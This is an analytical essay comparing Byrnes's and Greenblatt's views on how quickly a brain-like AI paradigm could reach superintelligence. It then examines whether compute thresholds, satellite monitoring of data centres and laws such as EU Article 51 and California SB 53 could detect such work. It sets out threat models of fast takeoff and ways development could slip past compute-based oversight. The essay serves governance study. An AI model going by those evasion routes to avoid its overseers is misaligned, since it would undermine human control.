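Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could train and run a human-level system, and says training would take less than a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4, which is at most about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten H100 chips running at full speed, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do that many in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects. A gaming chip that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than six years, so his single-chip guess requires training to use far less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. He bases these figures on his views about what the brain computes, without any experiment to support them.

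Greenblatt thinks that more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. That would be a clear warning sign, at least to people inside the company that trained it.

By Byrnes's figures, big laboratories have more than enough compute for an inefficient early version of the method. If the finished method needs 2 × 10²² operations, a version a thousand times less efficient needs only as many as GPT-4's training did. But a big laboratory might ignore a method that performs worse than language models in small tests. Greenblatt's warning sign therefore depends on such a laboratory taking the method seriously early.

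Byrnes thinks developers would make most of the easy efficiency gains while the method was still obscure. Few people would start a year-long training run if they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster and then finish the same run much sooner.

### How quickly would it become efficient?

Byrnes challenges people who expect a slower transition to name an obstacle that would keep the method below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years of work after it can already do impressive things. Greenblatt names inefficiency, because the first version to match top human experts might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime involves, and closing that gap would take time.

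In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes thinks the history of language models mostly supports the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The alternative view is that they have to find a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years and add up to a gain of several orders of magnitude. Leaving aside the transformer and Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's training recipe, he estimates that better core algorithms have reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

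Drawing partly on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that using only part of the network for each token contributed a factor of two or three, five other changes together contributed a factor of less than 1.5, and everything else might have contributed a factor of two. Multiplied together, these come to at most nine.

He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

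| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better suited to the chips | 2.5 |

A method that didn't rely on human data wouldn't get the eightfold gain from better data. If hardware gains are also excluded, researchers would have a factor of 12.5 left to find, far less than Greenblatt's thousand. But the breakdown is a guess that Byrnes chose to fit the total. He also admits that he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model.

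MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by contrast, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025, counting improvements in later stages of training. That estimate depends heavily on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms by using a great deal of computing power. Later models could therefore match them using far less, even if algorithms at the frontier had not improved as much.

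These rates imply very different times for closing a thousandfold gap:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms) | 26 years |
| 3-fold (the rate assumed earlier for language models) | 6.3 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI's low estimate) | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's high estimate) | 1.7 years |

Byrnes wouldn't accept the 26-year figure. He thinks progress was slow only because developers had already made most of the available gains. If that's also true of the new method, there would be no thousandfold gap by the time anybody noticed the method. He adds that experiments would be cheap, so researchers could run many more of them than they can with language models.

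The history of language models can't settle this, since slow progress could mean either that few improvements remained or that the remaining ones were hard to find. Even Greenblatt expects takeoff to last only about six months to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, with some chance that it lasts closer to a decade. The two disagree more about how much would be visible beforehand than about how long takeoff would last.

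### Could developers mix in imitation?

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with what they already have. They could start with a language model or train the new system on huge amounts of human work, even if brains don't learn that way. This would make early versions useful sooner and so spread progress over a longer period.

Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. When a remark appears repeatedly in a certain context in its training data, a language model learns to produce that remark in that context. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If her brain made her repeat his words instead, Byrnes expects she would learn less. He also thinks a system that relied on imitation would do no better than existing language models, so it would fall outside his argument, which covers only what happens after the new method starts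 to beat them.

Greenblatt answers that training on miscellaneous code makes language models better at many other things, so models can learn more from imitation than how to repeat what they saw. He also says that the brain's algorithm needn't be able to use imitation directly, as long as developers can find some way to benefit from the data. This requirement is modest, and AlphaGo met it. But a hybrid is likely only if the same people have both the new method and a good language model, and Byrnes expects the method to come from a small group that few people have heard of.

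### Did evolution need useful stages?

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be partly useful. Evolution searches locally, so it should have reached the human brain through many small innovations that each helped the animals that had them. The commenter allows that one innovation might still account for most of the value.

Another commenter replies that engineers may not copy the brain's parts in the order they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine from simpler engines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the final piece is added. Rat brains may also already have all the fundamental mechanisms, and much of later evolution may have gone into problems such as supplying a larger brain with oxygen. A researcher could skip those problems by changing one number and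 buying more chips.

Byrnes accepts that early versions of the system will work less well than later ones. He thinks it will become impressive only near the end of development, because language models have set a high standard. The first commenter asks why most of the work should come before that point. Suppose the brain uses 20 innovations, and researchers have found enough of them to build an AI that is only as capable as an unskilled worker, or one that is extremely expensive to run. People would notice it, and finding the remaining innovations could still take a long time.

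If each innovation took 30 person-years to find, Byrnes's upper limit would allow only one more after the first impressive result. If the method became impressive after 15 innovations and needed five more, the remaining work would take 150 person-years. A team of 15 would need ten years to do it, but a team of 100 would need only 18 months if they could divide it up. The first impressive result would attract more researchers, so superintelligence could arrive within two years of it even if the commenter is right about useful stages. The public would still have 18 months to see it coming.

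### Would a slightly worse version make money?

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before developers have put the new method to much use, even inside their own laboratories. Computing costs would be so low that they wouldn't need revenue to buy more chips, and their engineers would do better to improve the system than to turn the current version into a product. They might also hold it back out of concern that it was unsafe or might be conscious. Byrnes thinks the method might earn some money in robotics but would otherwise get about as much attention as probabilistic programming, a branch of AI with a few benchmark wins and niche uses.

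This conflicts with Christiano's argument in *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that transforms the world almost as much. On this view, the slightly worse version would make money and attract attention. But Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

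In a debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will nearly always come first but denies that it has to be useful. The first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago, was almost critical (able to sustain a chain reaction) an hour before it became critical, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency that used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

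Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what to conclude from chimpanzees, which have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of the impact on the world. Christiano says this is because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He expects the usefulness of AI to improve more smoothly because developers will deliberately work on it. Yudkowsky replies that evolution wasn't selecting humans for building nuclear plants either, yet a fairly small change in brain design made people capable of it. He takes this to show that some small design changes bring ability in many fields at once.

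Christiano's explanation works well for language models, which companies have sold and improved at every stage. It works less well for an obscure method, because few people will pay to improve something worse than what they already have. But once the method beat language models at even one use, such as robots that learn a new task within hours, companies would have a commercial reason to improve it.

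Even steady improvement could go unnoticed until late. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The AI would get from 5 to 66 in less than two and a half years.

### Laboratories betting on other methods

Several well-known researchers have started companies to pursue something other than larger language models:

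| Founder | Company | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Advanced Machine Intelligence | models that learn to predict how the world changes, largely from video |
| David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project | Ineffable Intelligence | agents that learn mainly from their own experience |
| Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | undisclosed |

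Each company has raised about $1 billion or more. At an illustrative $2 an hour per H100, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year, enough to run the large, inefficient first version that Greenblatt expects. Byrnes's scenario needs about ten H100s, which would cost $350,000 to rent for two years. A university group could afford that, so watching for large investments wouldn't reveal such a project.

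The best-documented results come from LeCun's line of work. In 2025, while he was still at Meta, researchers there trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This useful precursor fits Greenblatt's expectation that new methods will show limited abilities first. But the model is a long way from general intelligence, and it needed far more video than a child could ever watch.

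Silver's earlier results in Go and chess are public, but they come from games with exact rules. Sutskever's company originally planned to release no product before superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan and publishes nothing, outsiders will have to judge its progress by its fundraising, hiring and use of chips.

Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who publish papers and code about toy models. Anyone could read them, but few people would know which ones mattered. He told Liron that AI researchers dismiss work that doesn't improve language models, which he compared to judging a rocket's heat tile by whether it helps an aeroplane. He also declined to describe the algorithm he has in mind, because he doesn't think the world is ready for it. Others who believe they know where to look could stay quiet for the same reason.

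### What would count for each side

No rival method looks close to superintelligence today, but this does little to show which of the two views is right. Greenblatt would expect it if nobody had the method yet, and Byrnes would expect it even shortly before superintelligence arrived.

Greenblatt's view would gain support if parts of a new method first became useful inside language models, or if a new kind of system did valuable work on thousands of chips and then took years to become cheap. Commercial robots that learned much faster than today's would also support it if they improved over several product generations without a sudden leap in general ability.

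Byrnes's view would gain support if a small group used a few chips to train a system that learned unfamiliar subjects as quickly as a person, without copying human work, and then improved it greatly within months. His view would also gain support if language models kept getting better at tests but still couldn't run months-long projects without human intervention.

Outsiders could miss even a successful result if they tested only what the system already knew. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to keep learning after its initial training, so it might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first tested but might be better than any human expert after a day of study. Evaluators would need to give it an unfamiliar subject and measure how quickly it learned.

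## Does a method's need for computing power decide who can see and govern it?

A method's need for computing power largely decides who can see and govern it. A method that needs tens of thousands of chips has to run in a few conspicuous buildings with known owners, while one that needs ten could run almost anywhere. But some routes to AI would be hard to hide for other reasons, because they need a large staff or thousands of microscopes. The compute thresholds in current laws count only the computing power spent on training, so they would miss several of these routes.

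### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why governments can use computing power to oversee AI. Large clusters are easy to detect because they draw tens of megawatts and fill buildings as big as several football fields. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is known.

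Finally, very few firms can make these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

The same paper rates compute against the other things a developer needs:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
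|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

If a method needs a lot of computing power, a government could monitor its use by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs, or by keeping a register of who owns which chips. The best time to look is during training, because a single copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen chips, and a thief can take the model anywhere.

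Sastry and colleagues look only at deep learning, which uses far more computing power than methods such as classical planning, and they acknowledge that this biases their analysis toward finding compute important. Their table therefore describes the current paradigm and doesn't show that compute would be the best thing to watch if another paradigm led.

### What satellites can see

The biggest AI data centers are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with computers that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

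Epoch AI works these figures out from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes from drone or thermal pictures. If it doesn't know how many chips a site has, it can estimate the power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle could easily be from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. That is accurate enough to show who has the most computing power. Monitoring sites this way also gives some advance notice, because the largest ones take more than a few months to build. They go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

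An individual training run is much harder to see. Suppose a developer trains for 100 days on H100 chips running at 40% of their nominal speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then needs about 2,900 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ needs about 29,000. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power, these runs draw 3.7 and 37 megawatts. Epoch AI generally includes only sites of about 100 megawatts or more, and it warns that smaller ones are harder to find. Both runs could therefore take place in buildings that nobody is tracking.

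A run can also go unnoticed at a big site, because the site may do many jobs for many customers at once. If New Carlisle were full of H100s and used all of them for one run, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days, but a photograph wouldn't show whether it had. Finding out would take reports from the developer or the data centre's owner, and Sastry and colleagues point out that monitoring what customers run raises privacy concerns.

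### Laws that count operations

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated in July 2026, keeps that figure but also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. A developer can contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk.

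The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Any developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their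 models internally.

Illinois also uses a revenue test, but combines it with a compute threshold. The state's bill applies to businesses that have revenue above $500 million and are developing a model above 10²⁶ operations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. It also describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard.

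A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue reflects past success rather than present danger. Safe Superintelligence, for example, originally planned to sell nothing before superintelligence. If it kept to that plan, had no wealthy affiliate and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would escape California's heaviest duties. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a release report for a model it never released. A rule based on revenue alone wouldn't cover the company at all until it started selling, which would be too late to matter.

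### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, the rate assumed earlier for language models, then a system that first took 10²⁶ FLOP drops below the EU's line after $t$ years, where

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{t}} = 10^{25}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\log_{10} 3} \approx 2.1$$

If the trend lasted for 7.8 years, the same ability would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, within reach of ten H100s. These dates depend heavily on the rate of improvement. The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP takes almost nine years at the 1.3-fold yearly gain that Byrnes estimates for core algorithms, but about seven months at 60-fold, the top of MIRI's range.

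As developers buy more chips, a fixed threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the unit didn't grow, there would be four or five models above 10²⁵ FLOP for each staff member by the end of 2028.

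Raising the threshold would shorten that list and make the first problem worse. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the number when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

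In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that writing such thresholds into law is short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her and lists several ways around a threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, using much less compute than training from scratch. Another is fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. California closes part of this gap by counting the compute used for the original run together with that used for later modifications, but its definition doesn't mention compute spent on the separate, larger model used in distillation.

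Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds for a more modest purpose, as a first filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Other tools then judge how dangerous those models are. They consider it misguided to argue over whether compute or capability makes the better threshold, because regulators can use both. This answers much of Hooker's criticism, since later tests will clear any harmless models that the filter flags. But the filter must not miss dangerous models, and better algorithms make that mistake more common.

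Heim and Koessler also think regulators should study effective compute as a measure. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 10²⁶, and the rule would still cover it. The measure would be hard to apply to a new paradigm because even the estimates for language models differ widely.

### When the computing moves from training to use

A model can also give better answers if it uses more compute while answering, and that compute doesn't count toward any of these thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could therefore match one trained above it. Jones's Hex agents did this on a small scale, making up for less training by searching more during play.

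Extra thinking tends to stop helping after a while, and researchers have to do a lot of work to get past each plateau. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute per answer might waste most of it.

Counting the compute used to run a model would be awkward because the total depends on what each customer does with the model. California's law calls for officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold that included compute from use would make both difficult. Compute used for reinforcement learning is easier to include because California already counts it as training.

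### What an inspector could look for

The table applies these points to the different routes. The sizes come from projects and estimates described earlier. The last column is a judgement about how training-compute thresholds like California's would apply, since no court or regulator has had to decide most of these cases.

| Route | What to look for | Rough size | Would a training threshold catch it? |
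|---|---|---|---|
| Language model at 10²⁶ FLOP | chips and electricity | 29,000 H100s, 37 megawatts | yes |
| Search program | chips in use | about 500 custom chips for Deep Blue | no, if people wrote its rules by hand |
| Agent trained from scratch | chips and servers running simulated worlds | 5,000 chips generating games for AlphaZero | only if the run were large enough |
| Symbolic system | staff entering knowledge | 5,000 people for a year to take Cyc to 100 million assertions | no |
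| Brain emulation | microscopes and tissue laboratories | about 16,000 microscopes to scan a brain in a year | probably not |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | almost nothing | ten H100s, 13 kilowatts | no |

A search program could use a whole data centre and still have a training compute of zero. Inspectors would see the building, but the legal test would not count the computing done inside it. Agents trained from scratch might also fall outside California's law, which covers only models trained on "a broad data set". Lawyers could dispute whether millions of games that an agent played against itself count as one.

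A symbolic project would show up in job advertisements and payrolls. An inspector could count its staff, but Cyc's history suggests that the count would be a poor measure of the system's ability. Brain emulation might be the easiest route to control before it succeeded, because scanning a human brain would take so many specialised microscopes. Governments could restrict access to them, as they already do with the ingredients of chemical weapons. Once a scan existed, however, people could copy it like any other file.

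Byrnes's scenario is the hardest to see and govern. Its ten H100s would draw about as much power as ten American homes. The 2 × 10²² FLOP he allows for training is 1/500 of the EU's threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known and developed. Knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would then help only marginally.

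That number depends on the method being public. While a single group keeps it secret, there is only one actor, and outsiders don't know which. The number also depends on Greenblatt's guess about compute. If he is right that a less efficient version will come first on a big cluster, and that version needs a thousand times as much computing power, it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Whether a regulator had any reason to ask about it could then depend on which of two seemingly arbitrary thresholds applied.

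### What could replace compute?

The most direct way to oversee methods that need little computing power is to monitor smaller amounts of it, but this would mean inspecting universities and small businesses everywhere. The chips forecast to exist by the end of 2026 are equivalent to 40 million H100s, enough for four million groups of ten. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any such monitoring, partly to protect privacy.

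Governments could rely on reports from insiders instead of tracking computing power. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks, and from 2027 the state's attorney general will publish an anonymised yearly summary of their reports. A similar channel for researchers in universities and small companies would cost little. But it would work only if someone in the research group recognised that an obscure result was dangerous and was willing to say so, and Byrnes thinks most researchers working on new paradigms sincerely believe their work makes AI safer. Compulsory reporting would catch more dangerous results, but it would also overwhelm officials with harmless papers.

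Closer surveillance of researchers would have much greater downsides. Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit how far governments can control talent. Visas and research funding are among the few accepted tools, and neither reveals what a small team has discovered.

Rules on publication would apply to the algorithm itself. Byrnes considers them too unlikely to be worth discussing. He cites American export restrictions that failed to stop an algorithm from spreading and that the courts struck down as unconstitutional. The American government also tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Such rules tend to restrict people who obey the law but not foreign or criminal groups.

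If researchers kept the decisive work private, fewer groups could copy it. But secrecy would also remove one of this route's few warning signs, the public papers and code where an expert might notice that work, and outsiders couldn't assess its risk or work on safety measures for it. Byrnes thinks that a leading group with excellent secrecy could slow down and test its system in stages, which might gain months but not years.

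Regulators could also judge a system by what it does, as the EU can when it designates models. Its scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the compute test missed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because it reaches many people. California's legislators instead narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, although they said in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The European approach is better suited to a change of paradigm, but somebody still has to know that a system exists before anyone can test it.

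Compute might still be useful for governance after training. Even if training takes ten chips, running 200,000 copies at one chip each takes 200,000 chips, and Sastry and colleagues think regulators could still identify who has the largest capacity for running models. Limits on that capacity could slow a developer that wanted a huge digital workforce, but they would not constrain a single system that was already dangerous on the ten chips that trained it.
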